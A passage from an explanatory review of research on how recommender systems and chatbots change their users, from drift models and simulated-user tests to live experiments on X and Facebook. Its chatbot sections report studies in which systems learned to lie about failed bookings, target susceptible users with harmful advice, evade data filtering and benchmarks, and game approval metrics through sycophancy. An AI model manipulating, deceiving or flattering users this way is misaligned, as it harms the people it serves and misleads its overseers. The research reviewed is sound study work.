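where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the person drifts, and a is the distance from the prediction to certainty (to 1 for positive scores, to 0 for negative ones). For a score of 0.5 and γ = 0.5, the recommender predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the true chance is 79%. Training raises the score to close the gap. The higher score comes with a gap of its own, so the recommender never catches up.

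Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the only resting point is a list of zeros, meaning a user with no preferences. If the items vary in every dimension, the vector formed by any other list gets longer at every update. If the item features are also uncorrelated and scaled alike, every non-zero score keeps its sign and moves away from zero. In simulations that started from real film and song ratings, the predicted chance of liking each item moved towards 0 or 1.

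The assumption already contains much of this result. It says that the person's true liking always exceeds a positive prediction, so her liking keeps pace with the recommender's estimate even for items she has never seen. The theorem shows what follows if people behave like this, but it is not evidence that they do. It also gives little reason to think that randomness would fix the problem. The recommender picks items with probability proportional to e^(βs), so its choices are almost random when β is close to zero, but the proof holds for any positive β.

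The paper also reports a live Facebook test that multiplied the ranking scores of borderline-nudity videos by 0.1 for people whose feeds had averaged more than 25% such videos over a week. After three weeks, with 37,000 users in each group, likes, comments and other interactions were up to 2% higher among those who got the change. The test didn't measure drift in users' tastes, but it suggests that a feed can amplify what people responded to in the past so much that it lowers the engagement it is optimised for.

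The users in all these models keep consuming whatever the recommender offers. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) extends the models to users who gradually stop using a platform, or who limit the drift in their own opinions by adjusting how much they use it.

### Badly served users leave

Departures can also compound. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a platform with 1,000 users, 495 in one group and 505 in the other. In each round, the recommender finds something for 40% of the first group and 50% of the second. Everyone else leaves, and newcomers replace them in proportion to the current mix of the two groups, because people tend to join platforms where they find others like themselves.

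Under this rule, the first group shrinks, on average, to about 470 after one round, 263 after ten and 112 after twenty. The share of all users for whom the recommender finds something rises from 45% to 49%. On a dashboard, the recommender would appear to be improving, but its success rate within each group has not changed.

In that example, the difference in service is fixed, but Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, show how it can grow. Their model has two groups of users, one that likes popular items and one that likes niche items, and the recommender predicts a user's group from her features. People in her group become more likely to come back if the prediction is right and less likely if it is wrong. The recommender minimises its average error over the users who visit. As users who like niche items visit less, errors on them count for less in training, the predictions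 about them get worse, and they visit even less.

Shashidhar and colleagues derive a threshold for the popular group's share of the population, above which the niche group starts to shrink. Under further conditions on how the features vary, it disappears altogether. The niche group doesn't have to be a minority for this to happen. In their baseline set-up the threshold was 0.35, so the niche group vanished when it made up half the population and survived at three quarters. If the two groups' features are different enough, the recommender can tell them apart and keeps both.

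The threshold also moves as people come and go. In one run with equal groups, it began at 0.532 and both groups visited more and more often, so early retention figures would have looked good for both groups. The threshold then fell to 0.49, below the popular group's share of 0.5, and the niche group began to leave.

The paper compares the model with about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. Among listeners who had at least 70% of their interactions with niche items, close to half later went 30 days without using the service, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular items. The pattern fits the model, but the data are observational, and niche listeners may have left for other reasons.

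The paper also does not show that average engagement rose. Users leaving would raise the average only if they were less engaged than those who stay, and some fans of obscure music are heavy listeners. In this mechanism, the recommender just adapts to its current users. The company chooses to judge it by average engagement per active user, which can make a loss of users look like a gain.

Leaving a service may help or harm a user, depending on whether there is another one to go to. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean and Curmei, 2022) studies several services that each retrain on their own users, while users move towards whichever service suits them best. In any stable outcome, each group of users is at a single service, and users do better than in earlier models with only one service.

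### Longer sessions than people want

The woman still watching clips at one in the morning hasn't changed her tastes or left. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model people like her as having two selves. An impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self decides whether to open the app and when she has had enough. In their model, the reflective self's preferences are what the person really wants.

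After each item, she still wants more with probability q, so on average she wants 1/(1 − q) items. While she wants more, each item is worth v to her on average, and her time is worth W elsewhere. Each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, in which case she goes on to the next one whether she wants to or not. Kleinberg and colleagues call p moreishness, after snacks that are hard to stop eating. Once she has had enough, every extra item costs her W and gives her nothing. The averages are:

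items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, she stays away. With q = 0.8, v = 2 and W = 1, she wants five items, and making the content more moreish has these effects:

| Moreishness p | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

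Engagement peaks at the point where the app is worth nothing to her, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness varies. If a company raised p step by step, it would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse when she quit. Engagement can also rise because the content is more absorbing. With q at 0.9 and p at 0, she would again view ten items, but they would be worth 10 to her. The company can't tell the two cases apart from the length of her session alone.

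The two qualities often occur together. Suppose the value per item is 2 + p, so moreish items are also more enjoyable. Raising p from 0 to 0.55 then lengthens the average session from 5 items to 6.2 and increases its value from 5 to about 6.5. Beyond that point, sessions lengthen further, to 14.5 items, while their value falls to zero. An experiment at low p could therefore find engagement and satisfaction rising together, but that relationship would not hold at high p.

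Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that when the most engaging content isn't the most valuable, there are only two possible reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos when a single short video would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising value. The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it infers their wishes from their behaviour.

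The sharp collapse happens only if the user predicts her own behaviour correctly and can stay away. Someone who underestimates the pull of the app would keep visiting even though the visits leave her worse off. The model also leaves out habit, since a session doesn't affect the user's later tastes. A ranking model that is rewarded whenever someone goes on to another item can learn which items have this pull. Designers can get a similar effect without any learning by making the next video play automatically.

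### Scores that count the wrong thing

The late-night viewer did watch for as long as the logs show, even if she valued it little. Logs can also record engagement that barely took place. Clickbait is the familiar example, and a ranking model can learn to promote it on its own. The people who design the product and define its metrics are responsible for a longer list of tricks.

If people watch for 30 minutes a day, and one in ten then walks away while autoplay runs for another 30 minutes, average recorded watch time rises by 10% to 33 minutes, even though nobody has watched any more. Similarly, if a woman who opens an app every evening also glances at it for ten seconds when a notification arrives at noon, her daily sessions double, even though her evening use hasn't changed.

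Surveys are meant to correct for this, but their timing can bias them too. Suppose half of viewers finish a video, and 80% of those who finish are satisfied, compared with 30% of those who give up. Overall, 55% are satisfied, but a survey shown only at the end of the video will measure 80%.

A ranking model can't turn on autoplay or decide when a survey appears, but it can learn rankings that score higher because of them. If autoplay is on and the model is trained to maximise watch time, it can raise its score by favouring long videos late in the evening, when people fall asleep. If survey answers count towards its score but the survey never reaches people who gave up, their disappointment doesn't lower the score. When a company also lets a learned policy choose when to send notifications, and rewards it for visits, the policy can learn to send the noon notification on its own. A/B tests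 can also select for such tricks, as they can for long-term effects.

A more basic problem with raw counts is that people who see more items have more chances to click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looked for early signs that rarely engaged users were about to become regular ones. About 4% of them did. Several shallow kinds of engagement changed sign as predictors once the researchers controlled for how much each person had seen. Saving items and engaging deeply with varied content were positive predictors with or without this control. These are correlations, but they suggest that a count of shallow actions partly measures exposure.

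### Credit for choices people would have made anyway

A recommender can also get credit for things it didn't cause. Suppose someone looking at winter gloves on Amazon clicks on a recommended hat. If she would have searched for a hat anyway, the recommendation saved her some typing but didn't cause the visit. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, call this a convenience click, as opposed to a causal click. They tried to separate the two using the browsing records of 2.1 million people who had agreed to share them through a browser toolbar. Over nine months in 2013 and 2014, about 30% of these people's visits to Amazon product pages came through recommendations.

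The researchers looked for days when visits to one product jumped to at least five times their usual level, while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed roughly flat. A book might get such a jump when its author appears on television. If interest in the recommended products hasn't changed, any extra clicks on them must come from the extra people who saw the recommendations.

In an invented example, a page normally gets 100 visits a day and 12 clicks on its recommendations. On the day of the jump, it gets 1,000 visits and 39 clicks. The 900 extra visits brought 27 extra clicks, so recommendations cause clicks on about 3% of visits. At that rate, they cause 3 of the 12 clicks on a normal day, and the other 9 would probably have happened anyway.

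Across more than 4,000 such jumps, the causal rate was about 3%, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that at least 75% of the click-throughs would probably have happened without the recommendations. They say this is consistent with a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site, where recommendations increased page views per user by 5 to 9%.

The estimate assumes that visitors on the day of the jump click as readily as ordinary visitors do. If people who came because of a television programme are less inclined to browse, the true causal share is larger than 3%. The study covered only one type of recommendation, "Customers who bought this also bought", and it counted page views, not purchases. Recommendations also have some value when they only make a product easier to reach. Still, a company that credited its recommender with every click would have overstated the traffic the recommender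 created by a factor of about four.

Two papers on Netflix deal with the gap between the viewing credited to a recommender and its real contribution. In the theoretical model of *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), better recommendations increase total viewing, but viewing that comes through recommendations grows faster, so the share credited to the recommender grows more than its real contribution. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) examines, for each title, how much engagement would disappear if the recommender had left that title out of its pool of candidates. Measuring this requires some deliberate exploration in what people are shown.

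### What creators learn from the ranking

So far the catalogue has been fixed, but creators change what they make in response to what the ranking rewards. De Pasquale and colleagues describe creators moving towards emotionally charged and sensational formats because these draw engagement. A myopic recommender then chooses from a different catalogue, so its users' options change even if their tastes do not.

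The quality of creators' work can fall even when the recommender measures it correctly. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) models a platform that sends each user to one of several creators, using standard algorithms that learn from how good each creator's past work was for users. Creators gain a point for every user they get, lose points for effort, and value future points less than present ones. The platform has to choose a creator before it sees the new work, so today's effort affects only future recommendations.

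These algorithms lower their learning rate over time, so each new observation changes their estimates less. This is sensible when the platform is estimating something fixed, but it also means that a creator's good video today barely improves tomorrow's audience. If effort reduces a creator's payoff by its square and creators discount each step by a factor of 0.9, effort can be at most about nine times the learning rate. That ceiling is 0.9 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.09 at a rate of 0.01, so effort approaches zero in the long run.

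Hu and colleagues restore it by having the platform punish creators whose work falls below a standard, so slacking hurts them immediately. They assume that creators plan everything in advance and know how the algorithm works, which most real creators don't, so the result is best read as a warning about incentives rather than a forecast.

In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model a loop in which people's behaviour determines how visible items are, and visibility shapes behaviour. In their model, giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation.

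Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. Clementson therefore thinks feeds can seriously harm the wider supply of information even if the evidence that they persuade individuals is weak or mixed. An ordinary A/B test would have trouble detecting this change, because both groups see posts by the same creators, who have already adapted to the ranking that most people get.

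## Experiments with simulated users

A causal model can show that changing users would raise a recommender's score, but not that an algorithm would learn to change them. To test this, researchers write a program that simulates users, including a rule for how recommendations change them, and let a recommender learn by trial and error. Because they wrote the rule, they know exactly how the recommender changed these users, and they can rerun the simulation with the same users and a different algorithm.

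The rule for how simulated users respond is also the method's weakness. A simulation can show that an algorithm learns to manipulate users when doing so increases its reward, but not that real people respond in the way that would increase it.

### Two tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues designed two tests in which a learner can improve its score either by doing its task well or by changing its own future data. The tests are so simple that any learner with an incentive to change its data should manage to do so. The learner is meant to be myopic, so it passes if it does not change its future data.

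One test is a prediction task. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is 0. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step, instead of varying with variance σ². The second number always has a variance of 1, so the expected losses per step are:

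guessing 0 and 0 every time: σ² + 1

guessing 0 and just over 0.5 every time: 0 + 1.25

The bad guess adds 0.25 to the loss now and removes σ² from it at the next step, so it lowers the total loss whenever σ² is above 0.25. A recommender would do something similar if it showed people a worse item now to make them easier to predict later.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move, which it cannot see. It gets these rewards:

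| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. A learner that always defects therefore gets −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. A myopic learner should defect, so cooperation is the sign of failure, because it gives up current reward for later reward.

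Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which replaced the worst fifth of the learners with copies from the best fifth at regular intervals. Each learner was still myopic, but learners in large populations often failed the tests. Larger populations are more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate, and shorter intervals give selection more chances to copy it.

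The time horizon partly explains this. After ten rounds, a copy that has been cooperating collects more reward than one that has been defecting, so selection favours it even though its own training never credited its earlier moves with that reward. To test this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that maximised reward over the whole interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

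But population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, so the horizon can't be the whole explanation. A copy that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to get 0, while a habitual defector gets −1/2. If one copy in a cooperating population starts defecting, it gets 1/2 once and selection spreads it, but within a step or two the defectors get −1/2 and selection starts to remove them.

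Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, can make the same mistake without any selection between copies. Krueger and colleagues gave the learner no weight on future rewards and had it act at random 10% of the time. If its previous moves had been evenly mixed, defecting would have averaged 0 and cooperating −1/2, so it would have learned to defect. But when a learner mostly repeats its moves, its defections usually follow defections and earn −1/2, while its cooperation usually follows cooperation and earns 0. Its estimate for the current move then includes the effect of the previous one, which can make cooperating appear better.

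In three of the first five runs, the Q-learner kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Over 30 runs, it mostly cooperated in ten, and this lasted even in runs of 50,000 steps. But Krueger and colleagues had to set the initial previous move to "cooperate" and give the learner an invented memory of a defection that had gone badly. Without this preparation, it always learned to defect.

A discount factor of zero therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. A recommender could make the same error if it couldn't observe a user's mood and kept showing her the same kind of item, because it would credit today's item with a mood that earlier items had created.

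### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network predicts what she will click on, and the service puts an article at the top of her page. Users of her type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much that article interests them. Their interest in its topic always rises a little, while their other interests fall. The user base and people's interests therefore shift under any recommender, and the experiment tested whether population-based training would add to the shift.

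One experiment started twenty recommenders with identical user populations and copied the more accurate recommenders every ten steps. Compared with running the same recommenders without this selection, copying made accuracy rise faster, made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and made interests change further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. These results held as long as the user types started out about equally common and users' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

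The extra shift appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above about 60%. Below that, recommenders under selection shifted their users less than the others did. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can respond to the incentive. But users also become easier to predict as they become more alike, so high accuracy may partly result from the shift.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. Several learners train in parallel in separate copies of the environment, and each moves to the next copy at every step. A learner that cooperates therefore leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours it. In the two small tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was populations of ten with one-step intervals, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context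 swapping also stopped the Q-learner from settling on cooperation in every run.

In the news service, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift under population-based training, and without that training it mostly slowed learning. The copies of the user population start out identical but diverge over time, so each swap moves a recommender to users who differ from those it has learned about. Real groups of users differ from the start, so a company that rotated its recommenders among them would have the same problem.

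### Profile, polarise, satisfy

The recommenders in the news service weren't planning ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested one that was. It makes 30 recommendations to a user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source, and gets a point for every click. Each session starts with one of five users, who have these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
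|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The recommender's only data are how many articles from each source it has shown and how many the user clicked on, which don't specify which user it is serving. Showing left-wing or right-wing users an article from the opposing side raises the probability that they click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on field research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, in which exposure to opposing views on social media sometimes increased polarisation.

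The recommender learned a three-part sequence. For about the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their political leaning. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now liked much more. With right-wing users, it followed the same sequence with left and right swapped. It showed centrist articles to the centrist user, whom no article could polarise.

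A rough calculation shows why the middle part increases total clicks. Suppose the recommender shows the strong left user eight right-wing articles in place of left-wing ones. She clicks on each with probability 0.1 instead of 0.4, so the recommender loses 2.4 expected clicks. If this raises her chance of clicking on left-wing articles to the maximum of 0.75, the recommender gains 5.25 expected clicks over the last fifteen articles.

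Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a crude baseline, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned about as much reward as the learned policy, yet the recommender repeatedly learned the polarising sequence when they retrained it. They take this as a further reason for concern, since training produced the more harmful of two strategies with similar reward.

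The baseline also polarised some users by accident and benefited from it, since about three of its ten random recommendations to a left-wing or right-wing user would have come from the opposing side. A cleaner comparison would be the same algorithm trained on users whom recommendations could not change. That recommender would gain nothing by spending a quarter of the session on articles that the user clicks on one time in ten, so the sequence is strong evidence of tampering even without the comparison.

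The sequence also appeared with four users who were not part of the recommender's training, such as one with a 0.5 chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 0.05 chance of clicking on any others. The recommender had therefore learned a general strategy for inferring a user's politics and acting on it.

The set-up made manipulation unusually easy to learn. Kasirzadeh and Evans used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every situation. Real services would need the neural-network version, but they avoided it because it might have settled on a safe policy even when a harmful one earned more reward. The simulated users also changed only in response to recommendations. Carroll and colleagues had already seen reinforcement learning shift simulated users' preferences in 2022, in work mainly about predicting and penalising such shifts.

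### Chatbots trained for approval

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now be trained in a similar way. If a developer trains a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings, the user's reaction becomes the reward, as in a recommender. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a chatbot that had already had safety training and trained it further on ratings from simulated users. Over several rounds, they made highly rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

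The experiments used four kinds of conversation, including therapy, political questions and booking. In the therapy conversations, users wanted support for something harmful, such as going back to drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. With political questions, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

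The fourth kind is closest to user tampering. A user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and then decides. The simulation assumes that those who go ahead have a good experience, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic, and these users give higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It therefore got higher ratings by changing what users did. In the therapy conversations, by contrast, it got its reward at once, without having to change anyone.

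Not everyone in therapy would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues also varied the share of simulated users who did. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. This policy earns the highest ratings because the other 98% would have marked the same advice down. The chatbot still learned to target susceptible users when the descriptions did not call them gullible. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find only about two with susceptible users.

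Standard tests didn't detect the problem either. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as before on published benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). When 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference in scores. Making safety examples up to three quarters of the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

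Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to spot.

When Williams and colleagues let the chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it was openly willing to deceive people for their own benefit. This may not be evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer. In exploratory runs with longer horizons, of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, which Williams and colleagues attributed to a weak training method.

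Language models, like human creators, can also learn from an audience how to write posts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write social media posts about news stories, let 20 simulated readers choose between pairs of posts, and trained the models on the winning posts and the readers' comments. After training, one model's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with those of its untrained version, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, even though the model was instructed to stay truthful. The other model's posts also beat those of its untrained version, winning 52.4% of comparisons, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

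El and Zou checked one of their results with real people, who saw pairs of sales descriptions and chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The model's ability to appeal to simulated customers carried over to people, at least for sales texts.

### When the approval comes from real people

Companies have trained chatbots on the reactions of real users, and the results support part of what Williams and colleagues found. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, a heart that users can attach to a reply. In a live A/B test, the version trained most strongly for this got 28% more hearts per reply. Its tone was more cheerful, but it scored 16% lower on helpfulness.

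The trained chatbot had also learned to say goodbye more often, using the word "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished talking. Meta had chosen hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to stay, but saying goodbye early gives users no reason to come back. This behaviour inflates the metric, and the test did not examine whether users themselves had changed.

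OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, which probably weakened a signal that had limited flattery. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the A/B test was positive, so OpenAI released the update, then began withdrawing it within days. The company had changed several things at once, so the ratings were only one likely cause.

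Neither company reported the targeting of vulnerable users that Williams and colleagues saw in simulation. But both cases confirm that real people's approval can reward behaviour the developer did not want, and that an A/B test based on this approval can make that behaviour look like an improvement.

### Language models in the role of the users

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to simulate the users of recommenders. A language model can react to the wording and tone of a post, which a formula for clicks does not include. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) simulates a network of such users, who write posts and revise their opinions after reading each other's posts. Opinions generally became more spread out and more extreme when the recommender suggested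 new contacts, or showed posts to people outside the writer's circle, than when there were no recommendations. The differences were at most 0.12 on measures that run from 0 to 1. The recommender followed fixed rules and was not optimised to raise any score, so the study is evidence that recommendations can influence simulated users, but not that a recommender can learn to manipulate them.

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested recommenders that do learn. Up to 20,000 shoppers simulated by language models each picked one product from a list. The researchers then retrained the recommender on those choices and repeated the cycle 15 times. The newer generative recommenders, which generate a product's code piece by piece, generally narrowed what each shopper saw less than older designs did. But the codes they generated could become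 more concentrated, especially in smaller models. This is the kind of drift that myopic models produce. The shoppers had to choose something from every list, so they couldn't lose interest and leave.

It is unclear how closely simulated users resemble people, and comparisons so far are not encouraging. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots and judged them, and the experiment was then repeated with GPT-4o playing each person. The simulated users ranked the chatbots in roughly the same order overall. But they were poor at predicting what a given person would prefer, they were much more alike than the real participants, and their conversations developed differently. Most work on manipulation depends on these details, because studying a policy that targets a susceptible minority requires simulated users who differ from one another in realistic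 ways.

Small changes to the instructions given to simulated users can also affect results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) examined language models that play customers of an AI assistant. Adding an instruction to use "please" and "thank you" sparingly moved 11 of 18 tasks to a different level of difficulty. A recommender that learned to manipulate users like these might be exploiting a habit that the prompt created.

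Simulated users can behave like people for different reasons. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), simulated users engaged mostly with posts at the top of the feed, as people do. People do this because they scroll and stop, whereas a language model receives the whole feed at once and tends to weigh parts of a long text differently depending on their position. A policy trained on the model's behaviour could fail with people who scroll further. The paper suggests using simulations to generate predictions, then testing those predictions in experiments with real social media users.

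## Randomised experiments on live platforms

Researchers test how real people respond to a recommender by randomly assigning users to different feeds and comparing what they later do and think.

Randomised experiments on live platforms are well suited to testing whether a recommender changed its users. Showing that the change raised the recommender's objective is harder, because a new feed can also suit users better, which could raise the objective too. On their own, these experiments cannot show that a policy learned to change users because doing so raised the objective, since they compare feeds and not training methods.

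### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) offered two tabs. "Following" showed posts from accounts a user followed, newest first. "For you" showed posts that an algorithm selected and ordered, including some from accounts the user didn't follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, without X's cooperation. They randomly assigned each person to one tab and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks that summer. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed surveys before and after.

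About three quarters of these people had already been using the algorithmic feed. The random assignment made roughly half of each group switch, so the researchers were running two experiments at once. They measured the effect of turning the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of turning it off among the other 3,759. These were the averages at the end:

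| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| No positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

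Turning the algorithm on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved an index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). This is a small shift. If views follow a bell curve, it would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

Turning the algorithm off moved the political index by 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.04 either way, which rules out a reversal anywhere near 0.12. Engagement fell by 0.06, which was not statistically significant either.

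Neither switch measurably changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes may be too rigid to change in a few weeks, but they also cite an experiment that did change affective polarisation by moving hostile partisan posts up or down X's feed. The change in political views seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, but the sample is too small to compare these groups reliably.

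### The accounts people kept following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to what people did with the accounts they discovered. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, while posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

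Some people then followed the activists they had seen. The researchers could check which accounts 2,387 participants followed. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Switching had no significant effect on how many liberal accounts or news outlets people followed. People who turned the algorithm off mostly kept following the same accounts.

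Suppose a woman on the chronological feed switches to the algorithmic feed, sees a post by an activist and follows him. If she later switches back, she will still see his posts, because the chronological feed shows posts from everyone she follows. A man who has used the algorithmic feed for years may already follow a dozen such activists, so switching him to the chronological feed would remove little of what influenced him.

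Data from users' feeds fit this explanation. After the experiment, the "Following" tabs of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed, a difference that did not exist before the experiment. On the three political questions in the table, the people who had switched to the algorithm also ended up with answers close to those of people who had used it all along.

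The evidence that these new accounts changed people's opinions is weaker. The researchers did not randomise whom people followed, so the algorithmic feed may have separately changed both their opinions and whom they followed. They also surveyed the newly switched users while they were still on the algorithmic feed, so the claim that the effect persists rests on a different group, the long-standing users who turned the algorithm off. A direct test would return the newly switched users to the chronological feed and survey them again some months later.

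### Dropouts, compliance and self-selection

About 22% of participants dropped out between the two surveys. The rate was almost the same for the two assigned feeds, but slightly higher among people who had to switch feeds (22.7%) than among those who did not (20.9%). If liberals annoyed by the algorithmic feed had been the ones to leave, the remaining users would have looked more conservative without anyone changing their mind. Gauthier and colleagues calculated the largest and smallest effects possible under such selective dropout, and concluded that it did not explain the result.

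In the second survey, 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the browser extension showed 89% compliance in the smaller group that used it. Because the main estimates compare people by the feed they were assigned, participants who ignored the instructions would make the groups more alike and the effect look smaller.

Self-selection is a more serious problem for the asymmetry. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so people on the chronological feed had mostly chosen it. They were older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. Reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry. But people who turn an algorithm off may also want more control, and may react differently when it comes back on. Gauthier and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out.

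The philosopher Belén Laspra raises the same concern in Science Media Centre Spain's collection of expert reactions, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). She adds that occasional users might be affected less because they see less of the feed. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán points out that everyone in the study already used X often, so it does not show how the algorithm would affect newcomers. This gap matters if first exposure has the largest effect.

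Another of the experts, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, thinks the political shift was probably a by-product of ranking for engagement. In his view, the algorithm amplified whatever political content was engaging, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be conservative. The same objective might push people in another direction elsewhere. If he is right, the shift was the kind of side effect that even a myopic policy can have. Gauthier and colleagues leave open another possibility, that the effects depend on what a platform's owner wants.

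The experiment is good evidence that the algorithmic feed changed some users' political opinions. It also shows that the feed raised engagement, but not that the changes in opinion caused the increase. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average as posts in the chronological feed, and more popular posts could keep people on X without affecting their politics.

### Facebook, Instagram and a copy of YouTube

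In an earlier experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

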